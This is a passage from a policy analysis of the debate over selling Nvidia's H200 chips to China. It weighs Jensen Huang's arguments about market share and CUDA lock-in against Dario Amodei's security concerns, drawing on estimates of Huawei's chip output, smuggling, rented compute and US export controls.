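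Huang's remark about electricity is a fair warning that "enables a weapon" could cover almost anything. But a government can hold a rival back only by withholding something the rival is short of. Huang himself says China has so much electricity that fully powered data centres stand empty, while Amodei thinks it lacks chips. Patel pointed out that the US already restricts the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. Huang answered that American companies sell China plenty of memory and ordinary processors, and that they are right to. Both statements fit a policy that restricts sales above a certain level of performance, and the dispute over the H200 is about where to set that level.

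### China already has chips and AI

Huang relied most on this objection. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, of a kind that is abundant in China. He said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped millions of chips, and that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. In his view, China had already passed the threshold for the dangers that worried Patel.

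Patel replied that there was no threshold. More compute lets a lab train a better model, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If American labs reach a dangerous capability first, companies also have some time to repair their software, which is Amodei's argument about time on a smaller scale. Huang called this reasoning extreme and "childish", as though any compute for China meant that America would lose everything. Patel said he had claimed only that each additional chip helps. Huang then asked him to acknowledge that each additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both claims may be true, but neither man tried to compare the size of the two effects.

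Whether to sell AI chips to China depends on how much the sale would add to the AI China already has. It would be crazy to sell nuclear weapons to North Korea, even though it has been testing its own since 2006.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks American chips have helped Chinese AI a great deal. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody has ever trained a Chinese AI model on Chinese chips. He put the leading Chinese models eight to ten months behind the American ones and said that their makers had used smuggled chips, chips accessed remotely and chips that Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell. His claim about Chinese chips is too sweeping if taken literally, because Huawei has trained its own models on its Ascend chips. Buchanan also worked for the administration that introduced the controls. But if he is right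 about the leading models, China cannot yet build models that capable without American hardware, and "a chip that they can make themselves" is true only of a worse chip.

Patel noticed that Huang seemed to be making two incompatible claims, that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do the same things without them. Huang said that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That makes the claims consistent but leaves open what "better" means. Huang said that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. If that were the only difference, Chinese companies that switched to Nvidia might gain mainly convenience. But Patel noted that the Ascend 910C has only a third to a half of the H200's performance on the usual measures, so a buyer who replaced Ascends with H200s one for one would also gain compute. A country with empty,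 powered data centres can also install both chips instead of replacing one with the other.

### China is a nuclear power and a trading partner

North Korea is a poor comparison for China. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and it is one of America's largest trading partners. Huang told Patel that China makes up about 40 percent of the world's technology industry. He called China an adversary and said he wanted the US to win, but he warned against "victimizing" it and thought it essential for American and Chinese AI researchers to talk to each other.

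Amodei is worried by China's strength in AI, though, and his essay says North Korea has no significant AI industry, so his comparison doesn't depend on the two countries being alike. He presumably chose North Korea because nobody would defend arming it. US trade with China isn't a strong reply to him either, since a country can trade with another and still refuse to sell it some things. Boeing has sold China airliners for decades, and the US has barred arms exports there since 1989.

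Taken literally, the comparison is less frightening when applied to China, which already has hundreds of nuclear weapons and would gain little from one more. But those weapons don't let China attack the US without facing retaliation, and Amodei worries that powerful AI might let it do so.

The objection is stronger against the comparison's tone. Amodei told the panel that the US had done "more aggressive stuff" to China that was much less effective than withholding chips. So he apparently regards an export ban as a fairly restrained measure that leaves room for trade and diplomacy, which few people would have guessed from hearing China likened to North Korea.

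### The harm depends on what people run on the chip

A nuclear weapon has one use, but a chip's use depends on the program it runs. Huang therefore bases his case for safety on how people use chips. He recommends talks with China and has said that the Chinese military will avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems.

Morales cites some evidence against this. Public documents show that Chinese universities with deep ties to the country's military industry acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips. He also mentions that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models. (Nvidia denies having helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently.) The DeepSeek case is more awkward for Huang, because an army that uses a civilian company's model benefits from the chips that trained it, even if it keeps American hardware out of its own data centres as he predicts.

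An agreement on how to use AI could still help if each side could check on the other. Huang didn't explain to Patel how that would work. Once the chips are in China, the seller has little power to enforce anything.

Patel's example, Mythos, was a real model, and the danger of a hostile government having it first is easy to understand. But Amodei writes in his essay that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with them. Biological weapons could kill millions, and he thinks AI may soon help individuals make them. He adds that even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks, so the worry is mainly about terrorists and disturbed individuals, and less about a government that buys chips.

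Amodei's "country of geniuses" is the main remaining reason to treat chips as comparable to nuclear weapons. People who expect AI of that kind within a few years can reasonably find the comparison fair, but others will find it absurd. The point about Boeing holds in either case, as long as Beijing having something like Mythos would harm the US more than the sales would benefit it.

### Such talk frightens the public

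Huang told Patel that scaring the country into thinking AI is "somehow a nuclear bomb" would do it a disservice, because everybody would come to hate and fear AI. As a warning, he cited past predictions that computers would replace radiologists, who he said are now in short supply. He said the forecasters had confused one task, reading scans, with the whole job of caring for patients.

In the autumn, Huang went further and described fears of existential threats from AI as "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). About a week later, Stan reported that Huang had pressed Amodei in person about his warnings (2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*). At the White House, Huang had also led a push to rename AI "super intelligence", which seems at odds with his wish to make the public less afraid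 of it.

Whether a warning is frightening has no bearing on whether it is true. The failed forecast about radiologists shows that confident predictions about AI can be wrong, but it concerned jobs and is weak evidence about what a government could do with a million chips. Amodei does not only warn about AI. He told the Davos panel that it would help cure cancer, that he was "not a doomer" and that people could address the risks if they worked together.

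PC Gamer, suspicious for another reason, argued that Anthropic presented its objection as a security concern because few people would listen to a company complaining about lost revenue. If so, the nuclear comparison was an effective way to get attention, but it was less suited to persuading people. Amodei could have made his point about Boeing with fighter jets, and a critic would then have had to argue about how much harm the chips could do and how many of them China could replace. Because he chose nuclear weapons, Huang could dismiss the comparison in a sentence at Stanford without discussing either question.

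## Huang's argument that sales spread American technology

Huang was also in Davos that week, but he and Amodei didn't debate. On January 21, the morning after Amodei's panel, Huang spoke on the main stage with Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock. He described AI as a "five-layer cake" with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, cloud services, AI models and, on top, applications for industries such as banking and health care. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026), he calls chips "the layer that I live in" and says the economic benefit will come from the applications. NVIDIA's own account of the talk, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, mentions neither Amodei nor sales to China.

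Huang did discuss those sales on television that day. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout* quotes him as saying that China's military doesn't use the H200 and that "we can't concede any market". He gave his reasons in two longer interviews, with the business newsletter Stratechery in March and, most fully, with Patel in April.

His position has hardly changed since. On December 1, about a week after Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive, Huang answered questions from two House committees. The thesis of his written statement was that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Alois, 2026, *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*).

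### How the argument works

Huang's argument starts with the programmers who write AI software for CUDA. They can use code that Nvidia has been building up for 20 years, and can run their software in every large cloud, on a desktop computer or inside a robot. Huang told Patel that developers also want a platform they can trust, so that when a program fails, the fault is in their own code and not in the large amount of code underneath it. So new developers choose CUDA, which gives buyers a reason to choose Nvidia's chips, and this in turn attracts more developers to CUDA.

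AI models run best on the chips their developers built them for. Engineers pick number formats that the chip handles quickly, divide the model to fit its memory, and write kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation. Someone who moves the model to another company's chip has to redo some of this work or accept a slower model.

Huang cares so much about Chinese labs because they publish many of their best models for anyone to download. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he named DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and said such models would spread from China to Southeast Asia, Europe and American industry. If Chinese developers build them on Nvidia chips, a company in Jakarta that wants to run Qwen has a reason to buy Nvidia chips too. Those sales help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and having more of its chips in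 use attracts more developers.

Huawei could benefit from the same process. Huang told Patel that if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". One model would do little damage, but he fears that the best free models would come to work best on Huawei's chips, and that buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East would therefore choose those chips too. American companies that use Chinese models would then be running them on chips that suit them less well.

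The revenue from China would matter less than Huang implies. Patel put Nvidia's sales at about $60 billion a quarter, and a million H200s might bring in about $30 billion, or half a quarter's revenue. Huang also said that Nvidia was short of chips. While its suppliers are at full capacity, selling to China adds revenue only if it uses capacity that other customers don't want.

His figures for China's developers are also imprecise. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China, but he told Stratechery that half of its AI researchers *come from* China. Many researchers from China work in American labs and would use American chips whether or not Washington allowed exports to China.

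### Large labs already switch chips

Patel's main objection was that American labs already use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Google trains Gemini on TPUs. OpenAI writes many of its kernels in Triton, its own programming language, which also works with other makers' chips. Patel asked why Chinese labs wouldn't do the same after buying from Nvidia.

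Huang answered, "I am the evidence." He said that Nvidia's success proves models made on its chips run best on them, and that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work. He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and credited it with all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. But Anthropic alone is enough to show that a leading lab can spread its work across several makers' chips, and Huang's argument depends on leading Chinese labs as customers.

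Neither man gave a measured cost for moving a model from one chip to another. The closest figures come from Huang's claim that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's software run 1.5, two or three times as fast. Those labs already used Nvidia chips, so the figures measure the value of expert tuning, not the cost of switching. A lab that moved to Huawei without such help might waste half or more of the computing power it paid for, but Huawei can also send engineers to its customers.

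Huang's remarks about profit margins allow a rough estimate of which buyers would save money by switching from Nvidia chips. He put Nvidia's margin at about 70 percent and that of companies that help customers design their own AI chips at about 65 percent. If the two chips cost the same to make and did the same work, the custom chip would be about 14 percent cheaper (0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86). A buyer that had to spend $50 million rewriting and testing its software would recover that cost after replacing about $350 million worth of Nvidia chips. A leading lab spends far more than that on chips, while a small company might never spend as much. If Huawei accepted a margin lower than 65 percent, switching would pay off sooner.

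Lock-in is probably weakest for the large labs whose models spread around the world, and Huang's argument works better for the people who adopt those models. When Patel pressed him, Huang told him to "go to the global south, go to the Middle East", where buyers want a model that runs well out of the box. A ministry or hospital group there may have nobody who can write a kernel. But many such customers rent a model from a cloud company, which can afford the engineers, and never deal with the chips themselves.

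### Cars, phones and processors

Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking in their customers, and that Chinese cars and phones now dominate. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said a driver can change brands the next day, but computing platforms are "hard to replace". His examples were x86, the processor design in most personal computers, and ARM, the one in nearly all phones. Both have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

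That answer works well for Tesla but less well for Apple. The iPhone has its own operating system and a huge community of developers, much as Nvidia has CUDA, but Chinese phone makers still won most of their home market with Android.

Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia's own workstations still use x86 and that many businesses have x86 software they don't want to move. But Apple moved its Macs from x86 to its own ARM chips between 2020 and 2023, which it could do because it controlled both the computer and the operating system and was willing to pay for the change. China's government can also push its companies to switch, and it has a stronger motive than saving money. Huang said he wasn't surprised that Beijing had been hindering Nvidia's sales, because it wants China to develop its own technology.

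AI is also making it easier to switch to other chips. Patel noted that a kernel is easy to test because it either gives the right answer quickly or doesn't, and AI tends to improve fast at tasks like that. Huang said Nvidia already uses a lot of AI to write its kernels. He had told Stratechery that all of Nvidia's software engineers use coding agents and that many hadn't written a line of code in a while. Coding agents can also rewrite CUDA software for another chip. Lock-in is therefore likely to last longest if AI improves slowly. If AI improves as fast as Amodei expects over the next few years, lock-in may not last long enough to matter.

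In 2025 DeepSeek was already preparing its models for both American and Chinese chips. In August it said it had chosen one model's number format for forthcoming Chinese chips, though Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also handle that format. In September it released another model that ran on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from the first day. If such releases became normal, Huang's "horrible outcome" would not happen, but Chinese developers would depend on Nvidia less than he hopes.

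Even strong lock-in would not by itself justify selling the H200, because all of Nvidia's AI chips run CUDA, including the much weaker H20. A chip does have to be good enough to compete with Huawei's, and the H20 may no longer be, at least for training. On the figures Patel used, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a third to a half of the H200's performance, which would put it well above the H20 in processing. Huang's argument therefore supports selling China a chip that can compete with the 910C, but the H200 is two or three times as powerful as that requires. A chip only slightly better than the 910C could keep Chinese programmers on CUDA while adding less to China's total compute.

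### The administration's version

The Trump administration makes a similar case. In July 2025, it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said at the time that it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a weaker chip. He argued that Huawei would use its home market to grow and then compete abroad. Sacks has also treated worldwide market share as a measure of who is winning the AI race.

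Sacks's argument relied on the chip being weak. The far more powerful H200 would take more customers from Huawei but also give China far more compute. His reasoning might still support selling the H200, depending on how those two effects compare.

The administration also has a programme for selling American AI abroad. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications by July. The packages that the Commerce Secretary approves may get help from American officials in winning contracts, government financing and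 faster decisions on export licences. In November the department chose 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry that the AI exports programme may change very little. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they argue that the government should use it as a tool of economic policy and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme spreads American technology only where the customer would otherwise have bought something else or nothing, so the number of packages sold doesn't measure its effect.

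Huang agrees with the aim but doubts that selling the layers together is the way to achieve it. He told Stratechery that bundling them would be "a terrible mistake" because the weakest layer would then limit America's success. For example, a customer who wants Nvidia chips and a free Chinese model might turn down a package that includes an American model. Huang would let each layer compete separately, which would also suit Nvidia's business of selling chips.

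### Third countries and China

The export programme isn't meant for China. When the Department of Commerce (2026) asked for proposals in March, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, spoke of exporting AI "to allies around the world". In a later announcement, the department described the customers as "trusted partners". The H200 sales would also differ from the programme's deals because China would supply almost everything except the chip.

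| Layer | Full-stack package for a partner country | H200s sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mostly local | Chinese |
| Chips | American | American, alongside Chinese chips |
| Cloud services | American | Chinese |
| AI models | American | Chinese |
| Applications | American, made for particular industries | Chinese |

In a partner country, the main alternative to an American package may be a Chinese one, and the customer is unlikely to build a model that rivals Anthropic's or Google's, so the risk is small and the US could gain in several layers of the industry. In China, the buyers include labs that compete with American ones. Better chips would help them make better models, which they could offer free to the customers the export programme is meant to win. Huang asked Patel why one layer of the industry should lose a whole market for the benefit of another, but American model companies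 could ask the same about chip sales to China.

Huang treats the two markets together because he thinks Chinese models will influence which chips other countries buy. Patel doubted that this would be enough to make Huawei's chips competitive abroad. Huawei's manufacturer is limited to an older, 7-nanometre-class process, while Nvidia is moving towards 1.6. A Chinese model would have to suit Huawei's chips so well that it ran better on them than on far more advanced ones. Huang replied that transistors matter less than people think. He said Blackwell's were only about 75 percent better than Hopper's, but design and software made the whole system 50 times better.

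The fifty-times figure is a best case, and the Institute for Progress had found an advantage of five times at most, though it may have been measuring something different. Huang is right that design and software count for a lot, and improving them would help Huawei make up for its older transistors. But Nvidia's engineers could also use them to make a Chinese model run much better on Nvidia's chips, since anyone can download and adapt the model. When Patel suggested this, Huang said, "We're going to do our best."

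Good American open models would be another way to keep other countries on American chips. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, suggested that someone in the US had to make them, now that Meta seemed to have fallen behind. Huang agreed and said that Nvidia had "a real capability" to do so. Such models would achieve much of what he wants in Indonesia without selling anything to China.

The two markets are hard to separate in practice, because chips and computing can reach China through other countries. In June 2025 Sacks called fears of smuggling overblown, since AI chips travel in two-ton server racks, eight feet tall, that an inspector can count. But counting racks doesn't show who is using them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia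 and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Senators also asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Two days earlier, he had told House investigators that he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. His answers suggest that even the seller can find it hard to follow a sale to a third country, though they don't prove that Megaspeed's chips ended up in Chinese hands.

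In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules for third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern training advanced models on American chips.

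That aim is hard to reconcile with Huang's argument. A Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia writes software for CUDA just as it would in Shanghai, and its models would spread just as far. If its use of American chips benefited the US as much as Huang argues, Washington would have little reason to stop it. BIS evidently thinks that, at least for advanced training abroad, the danger from the models outweighs the benefit.

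### What the US gains when a rival uses its chips

Huang conceded to Patel that running on Nvidia hardware would not make a dangerous Chinese hacking model any better. He then said that if the next few years are critical, it is even more important for the world to build its models on American technology. When Patel asked how that would prevent an attack, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way."

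With that answer, Huang gave up any claim that American chips would make a Chinese model safer. A chip does the calculations it receives, whoever made it. Later in the conversation he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He argued that in return the US would get technological leadership, developers who work on American technology, and American chips that are the best choice when Chinese models reach other countries. These benefits are real if lock-in works, but they are all commercial or long-term, and none would help a hospital whose computers had been hacked.

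Supporters of the sales sometimes add that dependence would give Washington leverage, because it could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, or repairs and software updates for the current one. But chips that China already owns would keep working, and each cutoff weakens the threat because customers learn to expect another. Washington restricted Nvidia's sales in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, so any Chinese company that buys H200s has good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

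In his December statement, quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang accepted that national security requires some limits on sales and wanted American companies to compete "within those boundaries". He also told Patel that American labs get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest chips, and that nobody was "advocating all or nothing". He and Amodei therefore both accept that some chips are too powerful to sell to China. The only rule Huang has given for deciding which ones is to keep America ahead, which could allow sales of chips one generation old or three.

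### Whether China's military relies on American chips

Huang claims that China's armed forces avoid American chips, partly because they have alternatives. He told Fox Business that Huawei and many start-ups make plenty of chips for them to use. This is a reasonable guess about what the armed forces would prefer, since an army has good reason to distrust hardware from a country it might fight.

The best older evidence suggests that China's military did use American AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined Chinese military purchase records from 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel, and found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies. Those purchases came before the export controls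 and before Huawei had much to sell, so the military may have changed what it buys since. The A100 servers at universities with military ties and the armed forces' use of DeepSeek's models are further reasons to doubt that the military uses no American chips.

By December Huang sounded less certain. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares his earlier assurances that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons with his testimony in the House. During nearly 12 hours of questioning there, he largely answered that he didn't know or didn't recall. A witness under investigation has legal reasons to be vague, so these answers aren't evidence that China's military uses Nvidia's chips. But he had stated his earlier assurances as fact, even though Nvidia can't easily see how customers use its chips after delivery.

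If Huang is right about the military, its example would weaken his case for exports in a different way, by showing that an organisation with demanding work and a strong enough reason can manage on Chinese chips. Beijing increasingly wants its technology companies to do the same, and the better the military has managed, the less Washington can count on CUDA to keep the rest of the country on American technology.

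## Whether a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI back

Amodei says Chinese AI trails because the US embargo keeps it short of chips, while Huang says China already has plenty. In the Bloomberg interview in Davos, Amodei added that the chief executives of Chinese AI companies themselves blame the embargo. He didn't name them, but several leading people in Chinese AI had said something similar, one of them ten days earlier.

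### What Chinese AI leaders have said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. MR Online later translated the interview.

On January 10, 2026, researchers from several Chinese labs met in Beijing for a conference called AGI-Next. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he explained that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments. When the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, Lin said 20 percent and called that very optimistic.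 (Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent".) The next day, Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) listed US export controls among the decisive factors.

Lin wasn't a chief executive, though, and he was talking about compute, not specifically the embargo. He saw some advantage in scarcity, because rich labs waste chips while poor ones have to fit their algorithms and hardware to each other. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu, warned at the same conference that the gap with the US might still be widening. He thought China's success with open models made the gap look smaller than it was, since most American models are closed.

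Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, was more hopeful and called China's chances of taking the lead "quite high". He named chipmaking machines and software among the obstacles. But he thought a bigger obstacle was that too few people in China would bet on unproven ideas, which more chips wouldn't directly change.

Liang's strongest statement came after Davos, at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. A record of the meeting leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, confirmed with one of DeepSeek's investors that the record was authentic, though DeepSeek didn't reply to them. Liang attributed every difference the investors saw between China and the US, including in talent, models and applications, to compute. People in Silicon Valley might worry that bigger models would stop getting better, he said, but DeepSeek had never had enough chips to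 find out. He said it would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the world's largest.

According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, less than half the 50,000 reported in 2025. The site warned that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript and that some numbers might be wrong. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company was 12 to 18 months behind the Americans and trying to catch up using a twentieth of their compute.

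Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to blame a lack of resources rather than his own staff. He also told the investors that even 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), roughly what DeepSeek was raising, wouldn't be enough to train a model of that size, so by 2026 money was part of the problem too. The embargo makes compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but American companies would probably have more compute even without it because they spend so much. And by April, as Huang acknowledged to Patel, Beijing was also hindering Nvidia's sales.

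These statements support Amodei on the main point, that a shortage of compute slows Chinese labs down. They give less support to his suggestion that the embargo alone explains it.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Chips differ so much that simply counting them isn't very informative, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the number for the H100, the Nvidia chip that started shipping in 2022. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing power, so it also counts as one H100-equivalent.

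Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be below 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent if the uncertainties all fall in Huawei's favour.

| Chip | Compute (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth |
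|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | 8.0 TB/s |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, does fewer 8-bit operations per second than the 910C it replaces. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, whereas Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the 950. A single flaw can ruin a processor, so large ones fail more often, especially on a less mature production line. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's processors about 40 percent smaller for that reason. Patel's figure of a third to a half of the H200's performance is therefore too low for the 910C, at least on paper, but about right for the chips Huawei can keep making.

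US-led controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC can still make 7-nanometre-class chips by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

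In 2026, memory limits Huawei even more than processors do. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the US restricted it in December 2024, or HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

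When Patel raised the memory problem, Huang said that China had "plenty" of HBM2, an older generation. That was partly true at the time, since Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also had ten times that amount in smuggled HBM, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

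Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025 and that several smaller companies shipped tens of thousands. But these companies compete with Huawei for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and developers can't easily combine different makers' chips to train one model.

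### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite photos of data centres are helpful because estimates of factory output rest on many guesses about suppliers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units on each roof to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They identified which buildings were running by looking for spinning fans and water vapour. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

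The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a wide range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. By that measure, the Huawei Horinger campus, one of China's largest sites, is a little over two years behind the record, which has been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

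One site can't show how much computing capacity a whole country has, but the sales figures support a similar conclusion. Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Even if each 910B counts as half a 910C, all of them together have less computing capacity than Colossus 2.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use American chips that don't appear in Huawei's figures. They bought some legally, either before the controls tightened or, as with the H20, while the controls still allowed it. Smugglers brought in others. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If most were Hopper chips, they would provide more computing capacity than Horinger has now.

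Renting may matter more, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of it there is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that in the spring of 2026 Washington did not limit how much computing a Chinese customer could rent, even on Blackwell chips that no one may ship to China. Its author knew of no provider that published the figure or gave it to the US government. BIS restricted some of this renting in November. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its own rules unless providers identify their customers.

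This uncertainty makes national totals rough. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the US has about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent, a gap of nearly five times. RAND, an American research organisation, thinks the gap in high-performance clusters could be as much as ten times. Lin's range goes up to a hundred times. Huang told Patel that the US had 100 times more compute than anywhere else in the world, in the same conversation in which he said China had plenty. A hundred times is probably far too high, but even a gap of five times leaves China with a serious shortage if its labs are trying to match American ones.

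### More chips, cheap power and better algorithms

Huawei has shown that, within a single machine, it can make up for weak chips the way Huang suggests, which is to "gang up" four or ten times as many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack joins 72 Blackwells. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that each Ascend is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but that Huawei's system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's because it has five times as many chips.

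But joining chips together doesn't produce more of them. To match Nvidia's output for 2026, Huawei would have to make about 39 million Ascends, and it will make 1.5 million. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year, but Epoch AI puts the number for 2025 at 800,000. He also said China had too much chipmaking capacity. That may be true of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, of which he said it makes 60 percent of the world's supply, but those factories can't make HBM or advanced processors.

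Connecting more chips also creates problems. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei matched this with 384 chips but can't with thousands, so software has to keep related work on neighbouring chips or the chips will sit idle waiting for data. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but it has seen too few results from real work to be sure.

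Huang's description of 7-nanometre chips as "essentially Hopper" is wrong about the manufacturing, since TSMC makes Hopper on a 4-nanometre process. It also overstates the performance of Huawei's newest chip, which has half the computing power of a Hopper.

Huang's argument about energy is stronger. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a tour of a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts. The builders had finished the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of American costs, and nearly 30,000 people were working on data centres in the surrounding zone. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips that an American company might retire, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. Huang told Patel that China has fully powered, empty data centres, which is what one would expect in a country where chips are scarcer than electricity.

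Huang's strongest argument is that most of the progress in AI has come from better computer science, and that a shortage of compute has pushed China's many researchers to invent clever ways around it. The models of 2026 largely support this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) but uses only 104 billion of them for each word or piece of a word it processes. Cunningham estimates that training it took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming a typical amount of training data, which is about a quarter of the threshold at which a 2023 US order once required companies to report a model to the government.

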